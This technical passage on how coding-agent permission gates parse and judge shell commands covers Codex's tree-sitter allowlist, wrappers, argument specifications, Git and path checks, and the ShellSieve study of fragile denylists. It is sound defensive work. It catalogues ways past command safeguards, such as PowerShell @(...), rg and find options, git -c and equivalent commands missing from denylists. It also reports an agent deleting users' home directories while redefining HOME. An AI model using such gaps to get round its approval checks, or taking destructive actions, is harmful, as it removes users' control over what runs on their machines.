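The shell's own code should give the closest match to how the shell parses a command. The libdash project makes dash's parser available as a library, which suits an agent that runs its commands in dash. Bash offers no comparable library. Its `-n` option checks a script for syntax errors without running it, but it prints no tree. Even a shell's own parser needs the right starting state. For example, when alias expansion is on, Bash replaces aliases as it reads the text, so the tree depends on the session's aliases.

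A hand-written parser can be designed to suit a gate's needs from the start. *ShellSyntaxTree* (Stannard, 2026) is one such parser for Bash and PowerShell, written in C# for .NET. It can flag a command as unparseable and give a reason, and it marks whether the analysis of each command it finds is complete. It also tracks directory changes, so for `cd docs && wc -l notes.txt` it can report that `wc` runs in `docs`. Neither the grammar of tree-sitter-bash nor its tree can provide this information. The drawback is that Stannard has to reproduce every relevant rule of each shell by hand. Stannard tests the library against a stored collection of commands with expected results.

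| Parser | Usable from | Relation to the shell | Text it can't parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree-sitter-bash | C, Rust, JavaScript, Python and others | independent grammar | returns a repaired tree |
| shfmt's parser | Go, or any language through JSON | independent parser | returns an error |
| bashlex | Python | port of Bash's parser | raises an exception |
| libdash | C, OCaml, Python | dash's own parser | returns an error |
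| ShellSyntaxTree | .NET languages | independent parser | flags the command, with a reason |

The last column matters most when a developer forgets to handle a parse error. With shfmt or bashlex, the code then has no finished tree to work on and will usually stop. With tree-sitter, the code gets a repaired tree, and the gate may approve a command based on that tree unless the developer adds a single line to handle the error.

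The parsers are harder to rank by their relation to the shell. A port of Bash's parser starts from the right grammar but can fall behind as Bash changes, while users may have found more of the mistakes in a widely used independent parser. Tree-sitter is probably popular in agents largely for practical reasons. It runs inside the agent's process, has bindings for the languages developers use to write agents, and supports many other programming languages through the same interface.

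### Why Codex asks PowerShell itself

Codex CLI uses tree-sitter-bash to parse Bash and Zsh. For PowerShell, it first used a small parser that OpenAI wrote by hand, then switched to PowerShell's own parser.

The change log of OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* (2025) describes a gap in that hand-written parser. PowerShell runs the commands inside `@(...)` and collects their results in an array, but the parser had no rule for this form and treated it as an ordinary argument. Codex could therefore classify a line as safe because it began with a harmless command, even though PowerShell would also run the program named inside the parentheses.

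OpenAI fixed this on 12 December 2025. Its engineer Michael Bolin looked for a PowerShell parser in Rust, the language Codex is written in, but found none comparable in quality to tree-sitter-bash. The best candidate was a tree-sitter grammar from Airbus's security team. Codex instead starts PowerShell with a fixed script that passes the proposed command as text to PowerShell's own parser and returns the syntax tree. PowerShell doesn't run the command at this stage.

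This largely removes the risk that the checker and the shell disagree about syntax, provided that the same version of PowerShell parses and runs the command. Stannard therefore includes a version setting and advises developers to change it when an agent falls back to Windows PowerShell 5.1. Parsing with PowerShell also requires starting another process, which takes longer than calling a library, and it works only where PowerShell is installed. Like tree-sitter, PowerShell's parser can return a tree for faulty input, but it puts the errors in a separate list that the gate has to check.

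## Splitting a command line into commands that can be judged separately

A permission rule usually describes one program and its arguments, for example "allow `git log`". To apply such rules to a compound command line, a gate has to split the line into simple commands. It also has to check the syntax between and around them, because a redirection or an assignment can change what a harmless command does.

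### The procedure

This pseudocode turns a command line into one of three verdicts:

```
judge_line(text):
    tree = parse(text)
    if tree is missing or tree.root.has_error():
        return ASK

    commands = []
    for node in all_nodes(tree):          # anonymous nodes included
        if node.type is not in ALLOWED_TYPES:
            return ASK
        if node.type == "command":
            add node to commands

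    if commands is empty:
        return ASK

    verdicts = []
    for command in commands:
        words = literal_words(command)    # quotes removed
        if words is unknown:
            return ASK
        add judge(words) to verdicts

    return strictest(verdicts)            # DENY before ASK before ALLOW
```

`ALLOWED_TYPES` is the node allowlist, the tree node types that the checker accepts. If a line contains any other type, the checker sends the whole line to a person. It fails closed, meaning it withholds automatic approval whenever it can't parse or interpret something.

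The function `literal_words` returns the words as the program would receive them. It can't rely on node types alone, because tree-sitter-bash gives both `notes.txt` and `*.txt` the type `word`. It also has to check for wildcards, backslashes and leading tildes, and return "unknown" if it can't reproduce what Bash does with them.

Without the test for an empty list, a gate could approve text in which it found no commands, because in most programming languages a check that every item in a list passes returns true when the list has no items. Codex's developers added tests for this case in February 2026, although Bolin, Hurd and colleagues expect it to arise rarely, if ever (*Commit Graph*, a log of changes to the Codex repository, 2026).

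A checker can also fail because its parser breaks down. Since March 2026, Codex has kept one PowerShell process running to parse PowerShell commands, instead of starting a new one each time. Codex numbers each request so that it can check which request an answer belongs to. According to Bolin, Hurd and colleagues, Codex can restart the process once, and it refuses to classify a command as safe if the process has died or its answers no longer match the requests.

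### Codex's parser for plain commands

Codex follows much the same procedure for Bash, Zsh and sh. It holds a proposed command as a list of three strings: the shell, the option `-c` or `-lc`, and the script. `-c` makes the shell run the next string as a script, and the added `l` makes it read the user's login files first. Codex parses the script with tree-sitter-bash and passes the tree to `try_parse_word_only_commands_sequence`, which returns either a list of commands, each as a list of words, or nothing.

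The function's allowlist in OpenAI's source code has eleven named node types:

- `program`, `list` and `pipeline` for the structure of the line;
- `command` and `command_name`;
- `word`, `number`, `string`, `string_content`, `raw_string` and `concatenation` for the words.

It accepts these anonymous tokens: quotation marks and the joining operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. It also accepts whitespace tokens, so the commands can be on separate lines.

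OpenAI's tests show which constructs make the function return nothing:

| Construct | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| redirection | `ls > out.txt` |
| background operator | `echo hi & echo bye` |
| subshell | `ls \|\| (pwd && echo hi)` |
| variable, even inside double quotes | `echo "$HOME"` |
| command substitution | `echo $(pwd)` |
| assignment before the program name | `FOO=bar ls` |
| operator with a command missing | `ls &&` |

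The list omits the node types for loops, conditionals and function definitions. It also omits `comment`, so the commented `git log` command from runok's README would yield nothing here either.

If the tree passes, the function reads the words of each command. The program name must be an unquoted word, so `"git" status` yields nothing even though Bash would run `git`. A double-quoted string in the arguments may contain only plain text. The function removes the quotation marks and joins the pieces of a concatenation, so `-g"*.py"` becomes `-g*.py`, which is what Bash would pass to the program.

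The word-reading code returns nothing for any node type it has no case for. If a developer adds a type to the allowlist but forgets to add a case for it in this code, the mistake causes extra prompts for users but no wrong approvals.

### How Codex's rule has changed since July 2025

The first version of the function dates from 24 July 2025. Until then, the Rust version of Codex could recognise `grep -R "Cargo.toml" -n` as safe, but not the same command followed by `|| true`. An older TypeScript version had handled such lines with shell-quote, a library that returns a flat list of words and operators. OpenAI replaced shell-quote with tree-sitter-bash, which it already used elsewhere in Codex. It justified the new rule by arguing that if two expressions are each safe, joining them with a safe operator gives a safe expression.

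Dates beside the lines of the source file show how the parser has grown:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | accepts plain commands joined by `&&`, `\|\|`, `;` or `\|` |
| 18 September 2025 | returns the commands in the order in which they were written |
| October and November 2025 | covers scripts for Zsh, then for sh |
| 22 December 2025 | accepts concatenated words such as `-g"*.py"` |
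| January 2026 | gains tests for double-quoted text with line breaks and for words with mixed quotes |
| 10 February 2026 | gains a separate function for one command with a here-document |

The allowlist gained only one node type in this time, `concatenation`. The July 2025 message mentioned subshells as a possible later addition, but the February 2026 version still rejected them.

Allowing redirections can change what a rule permits. On 16 February 2026, OpenAI's Dylan Hurd made a change intended to let `echo hello > output.txt` match a rule that allows `echo`. An allow rule that stops working when output goes to a file looks broken to users. But someone who allows `echo` probably expects it only to print text, and with a redirection it can overwrite a file. Five days later, a follow-up limited the function involved to scripts that contain a here-document, so it returns nothing for `echo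 hello > output.txt`. The follow-up's commit message, "Quick fix", includes no reason for the change.

### Combining the verdicts

OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation of Codex's permission rules, lists three decisions: `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`. Codex applies the most restrictive decision when several rules match one command or when a line contains several commands. Even if a rule allows `git add`, Codex won't automatically allow a line that continues with `&& rm -rf /`, because it judges `rm -rf /` separately.

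The gate has to judge every command in the line, even one that may never run. In `npm test || git status`, Bash runs `git status` only if the tests fail, and the gate checks the line before the tests run.

A wrong `allow` from these rules can cause harm because it lets the command run outside Codex's sandbox without a prompt. With the `untrusted` setting, Codex automatically runs only known-safe read operations, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

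Whether safe commands remain safe when joined depends on what "safe" means. The four operators don't change a command's words, but one command can affect later ones. In `cd docs && wc -l notes.txt`, `cd` determines which `notes.txt` `wc` reads. A pipe passes data from one program to the next, and some programs execute their input, as `sh` does when run without arguments. So a program belongs on the safe list only if it is harmless with any input and in any directory the line can reach.

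Judging each command separately doesn't cover the flow of data between them. A user may allow one program to read a private file and another to send data over the network without meaning to allow a pipe from the first to the second. Salesforce's *safe commands*, the documentation of the approval list for its Agentforce coding agent, cites this risk. Agentforce always requires manual approval for pipelines and redirections, whatever is on the list. This rule is simple, but it makes the user approve even `ls | wc -l`. A gate can avoid many of these prompts by keeping programs that send data or execute their input off the safe list.

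When a script contains something Codex can't split, Codex applies the rules to the whole invocation, `["bash", "-lc", "<full script>"]`. OpenAI calls this behavior conservative, and for allow rules it is, unless the user has allowed `bash` itself, which approves every script Codex can't split.

The fallback is less protective for deny rules. The program name in the unsplit invocation is `bash`, so a rule that forbids another program doesn't match, and the result depends on the approval setting and the sandbox. A better gate would apply deny rules to any commands it can recognise in the tree, while still refusing to approve the line automatically. The pseudocode above would need this addition, because it returns ASK at the first unsupported node, before it has judged any command.

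A person asked about a command line also needs an accurate description of it. Since March 2026, Codex has shown a single "Unknown" for the whole command if it can't identify every stage. A summary of only the recognised stages could make the line look more harmless than it is.

### Three lines worked through

Suppose a policy allows `grep`, `head`, `echo`, `wc` and `git status`, and sends `git push` to a person. OpenAI's *fix*, a commit that extended Codex's list of trusted programs, shows that the first four were already on the list in July 2025.

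**Approved**

```
grep -n "fix; test" notes.txt | head -5 && echo 'search finished'
```

The tree has no errors. A `list` node contains a `pipeline` node, the operator `&&` and a `command` node, and the pipeline contains two more commands. All the node types are on Codex's list, and so are the operators. The semicolon lies inside a `string` node, so it separates nothing. The checker obtains three lists of words:

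```
["grep", "-n", "fix; test", "notes.txt"]
["head", "-5"]
["echo", "search finished"]
```

The policy allows each of them, so the gate approves the line.

**Escalated because of one command**

```
git status && git push origin main
```

This line also passes the walk. It gives `["git", "status"]`, which the policy allows, and `["git", "push", "origin", "main"]`, which the policy doesn't let the gate approve on its own. The stricter verdict applies to the whole line, so the gate asks for approval before Bash runs either command. If the rule for `git push` were `forbidden`, the gate would refuse the line without asking.

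If an agent ran `git status` alone while the user decided about the push, it would no longer be running the line the model proposed. Splitting a line for execution can change its meaning, because the second command might depend on the first one's exit status or on a directory change. It is simpler to return the whole line to the model, which can propose the parts separately.

**Escalated because of an unsupported construct**

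```
wc -l "release notes.txt" 2>/dev/null
```

This is the line-count command from the first section. The tree has no errors, and the policy allows `wc`. But the root contains a `redirected_statement` node, which isn't on Codex's list, so the function returns nothing without reading the command's words. As a result, the gate prompts for approval of a harmless command. A developer could avoid this prompt by adding the redirection node types to the list and writing code that reads the redirection's target and accepts `/dev/null`.

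### Why the checker lists accepted nodes

A checker could also search the tree for known dangerous constructs, such as a redirection to a system path or a `command` node with the name `rm`, and ignore everything else. The agent-code-lib module that looks for system paths in redirections works this way. This approach causes fewer prompts because unfamiliar but harmless constructs don't trigger them.

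Suppose the model proposes this line:

```
export EDITOR=nano && git status
```

tree-sitter-bash gives `export` a node type of its own, `declaration_command`. A checker that collects `command` nodes and ignores other types would find only `git status` and approve the line. `EDITOR` determines which program Git opens for a commit message, so in a long-lived session the ignored half can affect a later command. Nano is a harmless text editor, but the checker would have overlooked any other value too. A checker with a node allowlist that lacks `declaration_command` asks about the line, even if its developer has never thought about `export`.

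The same difference matters when a new version of the grammar adds a node type. The allowlist causes prompts until somebody adds the type to it, whereas the search silently skips the type. Codex's earlier PowerShell parser had a similar weakness with `@(...)`.

An allowlist takes more work to make usable, because developers have to examine each construct and write code for it, and users see unnecessary prompts in the meantime. It also doesn't protect against a parser differential, where the checker's parser and the shell read the same text as different commands. If tree-sitter-bash wrongly parses a piece of text as a plain `word`, the allowlist accepts it.

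Searching for dangerous commands is reasonable when the checker is only a convenience. *bash safety.rs*, a module of a coding agent written in Rust, splits each pipeline segment into tokens and compares them with a list of dangerous forms. Its documentation calls its handling of segments it can't parse "fail-open". It also describes the model as semi-trusted and the classification as part of the user interface, not a security boundary. Like a text rule, such a search can catch honest mistakes but won't stop an attacker who knows the list.

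### Redirections, subshells, loops and here-documents

Codex's function handles few constructs, and developers can test it thoroughly. Other checkers accept more of the language. longline, for example, converts the tree into a smaller structure of its own and then collects every simple command inside it:

| Construct | Codex's plain-command function | longline |
|---|---|---|
| redirection | returns nothing | records the file descriptor, operator and target |
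| subshell | returns nothing | collects the commands inside |
| loop or conditional | returns nothing | collects the commands in the condition and in every branch |
| substitution | returns nothing | collects the inner command as well as the outer one |
| comment | returns nothing | treats it as an empty statement, which it allows |

The checker needs all three recorded items to judge a redirection. `2>/dev/null` discards errors, `> results.txt` creates or empties a file, and `>> results.txt` adds to it. longline distinguishes seven operators, including one that only reads. A policy can then allow input from project files and output to `/dev/null`, and require approval for all other redirections.

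A directory change inside a subshell lasts only until the closing parenthesis. In `(cd docs && ls); wc -l notes.txt`, `wc` runs in the original directory. A checker that flattens the line into a list of three commands can still judge the program names correctly, but to resolve paths it has to track where the subshell ends.

A loop can run the same command text many times with different values. For example, longline collects `echo $f` once from `for f in *.yaml; do echo $f; done`, so the approval has to hold for every value that `f` can take. That is easy to ensure for `echo`, which only prints its arguments, but much harder for a program that writes to the file it is given. The checker also has to judge every branch of `if` and `case`, for the same reason that it judges both sides of `||`.

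When a command line defines a function, longline also collects the commands in the function's body, even though Bash doesn't run them until the function is called. A later line in the same session may call the function by a name that looks like an ordinary program, so the definition is the right place to judge the body.

Substitutions can contain further substitutions. *agent-shell-parser 0.4.2*, a Rust library built on tree-sitter-bash, turns each one into a nested pipeline, so a checker can judge the innermost command first and work outwards. The nested pipelines show which commands will run, but not what text the inner command will insert into the outer one.

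Developers who accept more syntax may also be tempted to accept imperfect trees. tree-sitter-bash can produce an ERROR node for a valid `grep` command whose quoted pattern contains backticks. One of longline's tests requires the checker to recover the name `grep` anyway, so that the command can match an allow rule. The user then avoids a prompt for an ordinary search, but the checker relies on a tree that the parser couldn't complete. Codex's function returns nothing in such a case.

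Here-documents gave OpenAI a practical reason to go beyond plain words. Models often run short Python programs by passing them to `python3` as input:

```
python3 <<'PY'
print('hello')
PY
```

The plain-command function returns nothing for this, so a user's rule for `python3` didn't match. In February 2026, *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix* (viyatb-oai and Hurd, 2026) added a second function for scripts with exactly one command and a here-document. It returns the command's words, here just `["python3"]`, and Codex compares those with the rules. The function returns nothing if a second command follows the here-document or if the here-document's text contains a command substitution, which counts as a second command.

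The function doesn't examine the Python code, so a rule that allows `python3` also allows any Python program the model writes, including one that deletes files or starts a shell. Rules for other interpreters have the same problem, because a Bash grammar can't analyse programs in another language.

### Commands that start other commands

A wrapper command, such as `env`, `timeout` or `bash -c`, starts another command given in its arguments. Tree-sitter parses `timeout 30 npm test` as a single command named `timeout`, so a rule for `npm test` won't match it, and a rule that allows `timeout` with any arguments allows every program `timeout` can start. The checker therefore has to find the inner command and judge that as well.

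With `timeout`, the inner command is already a list of separate words. The checker skips the duration and judges `["npm", "test"]`. It has to recognize the wrapper's options to find where the inner command starts, because the `-k 5` in `timeout -k 5 30 npm test` moves the program name two words later. If it doesn't recognize an option, it should ask for approval.

The checker should keep the words as a list while it does this. If it joined `grep`, `-n` and `fix; test` with spaces and parsed the result again, the semicolon would split one command into two. longline takes the inner command as a slice of the existing list, so each argument also keeps its label recording how it was written in the original text.

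The checker needs those labels to handle `bash -c`, whose inner command is a single string that a second shell will parse. The checker can parse that string only if it knows exactly what the second shell will receive, so comments in longline's source code forbid parsing any argument that longline labels unsafe.

| Command | longline's label for the script | Can the checker parse the script again? |
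|---|---|---|
| `bash -c ls` | plain word | yes |
| `bash -c 'ls docs && pwd'` | single-quoted string | yes |
| `bash -c "ls docs"` | double-quoted string without expansions | yes |
| `bash -c "ls $dir"` | unsafe | no |
| `bash -c 'ls '"docs"` | unsafe | no |

The variable in the fourth line is more of a problem than it would be in an ordinary argument. In `ls "$dir"`, the value stays a single argument. In `bash -c "ls $dir"`, the first shell inserts the value into the script, and the second shell parses it as code. If `dir` holds `docs; date`, the second shell runs `date`.

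Single quotes delay the expansion until the inner shell runs. In `bash -c 'ls $dir'`, the first shell passes on `ls $dir` unchanged, so the checker can parse it. The checker treats the variable in this inner script like any other, which for a checker like Codex's means asking the user for approval.

longline does not parse any concatenation used as a script, so it occasionally prompts for harmless commands such as the last line in the table. A checker could work out that line's value by joining the two pieces, as Codex does for ordinary arguments, but a mistake in joining them would be more serious in a script than in a file name, because the result is code.

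Wrappers can also contain wrappers. runok lets users declare wrappers as patterns, such as `sudo <cmd>` and `bash -c <cmd>`, and unwraps them repeatedly. Its README shows a deny rule for `rm -rf /` that still applies when the command is inside `bash -c` inside `sudo`. A gate should limit the number of levels it unwraps and ask for approval of anything deeper, so that a contrived command can't take up too much processing time.

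A command can be harmful even when the command inside it is harmless. `sudo` runs a program with an administrator's rights, so a policy that allows `cat notes.txt` needn't allow `sudo cat notes.txt`. The gate should judge the wrapper too and keep the stricter verdict. `xargs` runs a command with extra arguments that it reads from its input. The text of `find . -name '*.rs' | xargs grep 'fn main'` contains `grep` and its search pattern but not the file names that `find` will supply. The checker can still apply a rule that denies `grep`, but it should approve the command only if the policy would allow it with any further arguments.

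## Judging each command by its program, arguments and paths

The pseudocode in the previous section called `judge` for each simple command but didn't define it. When `judge` is called, the gate has extracted the words the program will receive but hasn't determined what the program will do with them.

`find . -name '*.md'` lists the Markdown files below the current directory. Adding `-delete` at the end deletes them, and adding `-exec` can start another program for each file. A parser handles all three versions equally well, and the program name is the same in each, so a checker has to look at the arguments to tell them apart. *Commit Graph* records that in April 2025 Michael Bolin changed Codex so that it no longer automatically approved `find` with any of nine options that delete files, write files or start programs.

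The search tool ripgrep (`rg`) needed the same correction. Codex had approved it by name, although some of its options also start programs. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, records the flaw for Codex versions before 0.9.0. OpenAI fixed it by removing `rg` from the list of commands that Codex approves with any arguments and giving it a list of forbidden options.

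### Three kinds of rule

Besides a denylist, a gate can use an allowlist of program names, which ignores the arguments, or a positive specification. A positive specification lists the options each program may have, the values those options take, and the number of operands. Operands are the arguments that are neither options nor option values, and are usually file names.

The rules differ most in what happens to something their author never considered:

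| Rule | Program missing from the rules | Option missing from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| denylist | not stopped | not stopped |
| permitted program names | asks | allows |
| positive specification | asks | asks |

Codex's rules for `find` and `rg` allow each program by name but forbid some of its options. *Module command_safety*, the documentation of a Rust module modelled on Codex, describes the same design. This design works only while the list of forbidden options is complete, and a new version of a program can add an option that isn't on the list. Li found that Mistral Vibe, which has hand-written checks for 15 programs, still approved 20 of the 55 inspection commands with side effects.

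The prefix rules that users write for Codex don't restrict the arguments after the prefix. Users can give each rule examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the file. This catches mismatches between a rule and its examples, but not a dangerous option that the user didn't know about.

### A read-only specification for uniq and sort

`uniq` removes repeated neighbouring lines, and `sort` puts lines in order. Both usually print their result and change nothing, so they appear on many lists of safe programs. But both can also write to a file in different ways.

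`uniq` takes up to two operands, an input file followed by an output file, so `uniq names.txt` prints to the terminal and `uniq names.txt short.txt` overwrites `short.txt`. Because there is no option to forbid, a read-only rule has to count the operands and accept at most one.

`sort` treats all its operands as input files, so counting them doesn't show whether it writes to a file. It writes to one when given `-o`, and `--compress-program` makes it run another program to compress its temporary files. A read-only rule for `sort` therefore has to restrict its options.

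To count operands, the checker has to know which options take a value. In `uniq -f 1 names.txt`, the `1` belongs to `-f`, which skips a number of fields, and the only operand is `names.txt`. In `sort`, `-f` takes no value and makes the program ignore case. The checker thus needs a separate description of each program. A small one might be:

```
uniq
    flags:                 -c  -d  -i  -u
    options with a value:  -f  -s  -w
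    operands:              0 or 1        (input file)

sort
    flags:                 -b  -f  -n  -r  -u
    options with a value:  -k  -t
    operands:              any number    (input files)
```

It gives these verdicts:

| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `uniq -c names.txt` | allow | one operand |
| `uniq -f 1 names.txt` | allow | `1` is the value of `-f` |
| `uniq names.txt short.txt` | ask | two operands |
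| `sort -t ',' -k 2 prices.csv` | allow | both options are on the list |
| `sort -o sorted.txt names.txt` | ask | `-o` isn't on the list |
| `sort --reverse names.txt` | ask | only the short form, `-r`, is on the list |

The last command is harmless, and the developer can add the long form when the prompt becomes a nuisance.

A mistake in the description can cause harm only if it makes the checker count too few operands. If the description wrongly says that `-c` in `uniq` takes a value, the checker counts one operand too few and can approve a write, whereas if it wrongly says that `-f` takes no value, the checker counts one too many and asks for approval. Developers therefore have to check each entry against the program's documentation and behavior on every system they support, because macOS and Linux ship different versions of these tools.

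The checker also has to read options the way the program does. GNU's tools accept several short flags in one word, so `-cd` means `-c -d`. They accept options after the file names, so the checker can't stop at the first operand. They also accept shortened forms of long options. A list of forbidden options has to cover every such form. If the checker instead uses a specification of what is allowed, it can accept the full spellings and ask about the rest.

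A variable assignment before the program name can change where the program writes or which configuration file it reads. Li's checker accepts only assignments that set the language, time zone or display. Wildcards can also change what a command does. `uniq *.txt` has one operand as written, but if two files match, `uniq` overwrites the second.

A description of `uniq` applies only if the command starts that program. Before February 2026, a Codex rule for `git` didn't match `/usr/bin/git status` in the check before execution, even if the user's policy declared that path to be Git. According to *Commit Graph*, Codex now applies the rule to full paths that the policy declares, but not to other paths. If Codex compared only the last part of the path, a rule for `git` would also approve a file named `git` that somebody had put in the project.

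Some tools store such descriptions as data. *safe-chains*, a Rust program that approves safe Bash commands for coding agents, keeps an entry for each command that lists its permitted flags and the options that take values. According to its entry for Codex, some subcommands only read while others change local state, and the command-line interface changes often. Each interface change can make the entry out of date. If the entry lacks a new option, the user gets an extra prompt, but if an existing option changes its meaning, the program can approve something the entry's author never intended.

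### Git subcommands

Until early February 2026, Codex treated a Git command as safe if the word after `git` was `branch`, `status`, `log`, `diff` or `show`. It therefore classified `git branch`, which lists a repository's branches, as safe, along with `git branch new-branch`, which creates one, and `git branch -d feature`, which deletes one.

OpenAI replaced this with a longer check:

1. Reject any command that overrides Git's configuration with `-c` or `--config-env`, because a setting can make Git start an external program.
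2. Skip other options in front of the subcommand, along with their values, and take the first remaining word as the subcommand. In `git checkout status`, that word is `checkout`, and `status` is the name of a branch.
3. Reject options after the subcommand that write a file or start an external tool, such as `--output`.
4. For `git branch`, accept only a fixed list of flags that query branches, such as `--show-current` and `--all`.

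The check for `git branch` is a short list of what is allowed. For options before the subcommand, OpenAI instead listed what was forbidden, but the list was incomplete. The code already recognised several other options that change which repository or helper programs Git uses, but only to skip them. Codex therefore approved otherwise read-only commands containing those options until a fix in March 2026, according to *Commit Graph*. With a list of permitted options, Codex would have prompted the user about them from the start.

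Correct arguments still don't guarantee that Git only reads. Git takes settings from the repository it works in, and some settings name programs that Git will run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a description of the software around a model that runs its tools, counts a `status` or `log` command as read-only only under four conditions:

- no global option redirects Git to another folder or configuration;
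- the command line contains no change of directory;
- the command line doesn't first create the files that make up a Git repository;
- neither the current folder nor its parents contain the files of a bare repository (one without a working copy) or a link to a repository that nobody has verified.

The condition on global options is the only one the gate can check from the Git command itself. It has to examine the rest of the line to find a directory change or newly created repository files, and look at the disk to find an unverified repository. Under these conditions, `cd docs && git status` would need approval, although both parts are usually harmless. Li's checker instead inspects the repository's settings before starting Git and accepts only settings on a list.

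Other programs have the same problem. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a sample rule for `kubectl`, which manages clusters of servers. The rule allows the subcommands `get`, `describe` and `logs`, which only query the cluster. But *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a cluster tool's configuration can name a program that runs even when the command only reads data. The rule is reasonable if the user wrote the configuration, but unsafe if the agent can edit it or point the tool to another one.

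### Interpreters and project scripts

A rule that allows an interpreter allows any code the interpreter is given, as with the here-document for `python3` in the previous section. A positive specification can still accept `python3 --version`, which prints a version number, but it must require approval for `python3 report.py`.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model can approve commands in the user's place. According to Chen and Lin, a built-in list of programs that run code sends interpreters, shells and the script-running commands of package managers to that model, even if the user has an allow rule for them. They worked out the list by experiment and found 19 entries. They also found that it omitted a standard utility that can run arbitrary code, and reported the omission to Anthropic. The list depends on its developers naming every program that can run code.

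Some familiar commands run project scripts whose contents don't appear in the command itself. `npm test` runs whatever `package.json` defines as the test command, and the agent may have just edited that file or the tests. If a policy lets an agent edit project files and run `npm test` without asking, the agent can run any code it writes. Compiling can have the same effect. `cargo check`, which OpenAI took off Codex's safe list in the February change, checks a Rust project for errors, but to do so Cargo compiles and runs the project's build scripts.

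*shell_risk.rs*, a module of another Rust agent, puts `cargo test`, `go build` and `npm test` in a separate class for commands that write only to known build and test folders. Well-behaved projects fit that description, but nothing in the command prevents a test from writing elsewhere. Because an agent's main work is to change code and run the tests, a sandbox is more practical than asking the user to approve each run. It limits the tests whatever they contain.

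### Checking paths

In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Deleting a temporary directory can take the same program and options, so a rule that checks only those can't distinguish the mistake from the intended command.

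To judge a path, a checker can proceed as follows:

1. Use the program's specification to find the words that are paths, including the values of options.
2. Join each relative path to the directory in which the command will run.
3. Follow symbolic links and `..` in order, as the operating system does.
4. Compare the result with the permitted directories, one path component at a time.

The order in the third step matters. `docs/..` usually means the current directory, but if `docs` is a symbolic link, the operating system goes to the parent of the link's target. A checker that cancels `docs` against `..` in the text would then get the wrong directory. Comparing whole components keeps the checker from treating `/work/app-old` as inside `/work/app` because it begins with the same text. If the command will create a file, the checker has to resolve the parent directory instead, because the file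 doesn't exist yet.

Permission to write in the project shouldn't include every file in it. A file inside `.git` can set a program for Git to run later, so Li's checker refuses writes there. It also refuses writes to an existing file with more than one hard link, because another name for the same file may lie outside the project. A link can still change after all these checks and before the program opens the file.

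Read-only commands need path rules too. Li's threat model excludes reading private files, so a command can satisfy the specification of `cat` and still print a private key, which the agent then sends to the language model. Blocking the agent's own file-reading tool doesn't stop a shell program from reading the same file, according to a UT Austin lecture.

With these parts, the missing function looks like this:

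```
judge(words):
    if a deny rule matches words:
        return DENY

    spec = specification for the program in words[0]
    if spec is missing:
        return ASK

    arguments = read_arguments(words, spec)
    if arguments is unknown:              # unlisted option or
        return ASK                        # wrong number of operands

    for path in arguments.paths:
        if path is outside the directories permitted for its use:
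            return ASK

    return ALLOW
```

"Its use" means reading or writing, as given in the specification for each operand and option value. Assignments and redirections are not in `words`, so the caller has to check them separately. For Git, the function would also need the rest of the line and the repository's settings.

The gate checks the deny rules first but relies on them least. If a harmful command is missing from the denylist, the gate still does not approve it unless it has a specification. A gate that approves by default would let that command run.

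### How much denylists miss

Chen and Lin measured how large such gaps are in practice by checking whether a denylist that blocks one way of doing something also blocks the others. They define an operation by the change it makes to the state of the file system, and study seven: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. Reading counts as a change because the content appears in the program's output. They call a denylist fragile for an operation if it blocks at least one of the available commands that perform the operation, but not all of them.

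Their system, ShellSieve, looks for such equivalents in three stages. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a program's documentation and proposes arguments that might make the program perform an operation on its own, without pipes or chains. ShellSieve then runs the proposed command in a sandbox on new files. To test for reading, it puts a random token in a file and checks whether the token appears in the output. For deletion, it checks whether the file is gone, and for copying, whether the target has the same content. If a test fails, the model gets the error message and can revise its proposal up to five times.

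The positive results are credible because a program counts only if it had the effect when run in the sandbox. ShellSieve applies the same procedure to the commands on a denylist to find which operations the list blocks, then compares the two sets. The full run took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

The 1,709 lists, containing 13,332 rules, came from project settings on GitHub: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The abstract also gives 1,709, but one passage of the introduction gives 1,731. Of the lists that block a given operation, 69.0% to 98.6% are fragile, depending on the operation. The share is also high for each of the three agents and for projects with many GitHub stars, though only 11 projects had 1,000 or more stars, too few for a firm comparison.

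Chen and Lin test three explanations:

- Authors may not know the less common programs. For most operations, rarely installed programs were indeed more likely to escape the lists, but for deletion popularity made almost no difference.
- Authors may leave out versatile programs on purpose, to keep them available for harmless work. Programs that perform several operations escaped a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs that perform one.
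- Programs may have abilities that their usual descriptions don't mention. The data contradict this. Of the programs whose short community-written help page mentions the operation, 40.1% were unblocked equivalents, compared with 5.7% of the others.

The evidence about versatile programs is weaker than Chen and Lin suggest. A program that performs more operations has more chances to escape a list, whatever the list's author intended, so the difference in medians reveals little about motive.

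The number of commands missing from a blocklist varies widely by operation. To block reading completely, a list needs 217 more commands on average, compared with 97 for writing files, 98 for creating them, 54 for deletion and only 3 for changing permissions. Closing the gaps for every operation that a list blocks takes 180 additions on average and up to 603. Blocking reading completely would also keep an agent from doing much work, because many ordinary programs it needs can print the contents of a file.

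A better parser wouldn't change these numbers, because Chen and Lin exclude flaws in the gate's code from the study and assume that the gate matches every rule perfectly. Parsing can show which program a command starts, but the gate's rules lack an entry for that program or for a harmful way to use it.

The true gaps may be larger, because the model won't have listed every equivalent command and the study omits network operations. But Chen and Lin infer what each denylist's writer wanted to prevent from what the list blocks. Someone who denies `rm` may only want to stop the most common accident, which the list does. A command that gets past the denylist also doesn't necessarily run, since most of these gates then check an allowlist or ask the user. The study is strong evidence against using a denylist as the main defense, but it doesn't rule out a short one for catching accidents.

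### Codex's list of dangerous commands

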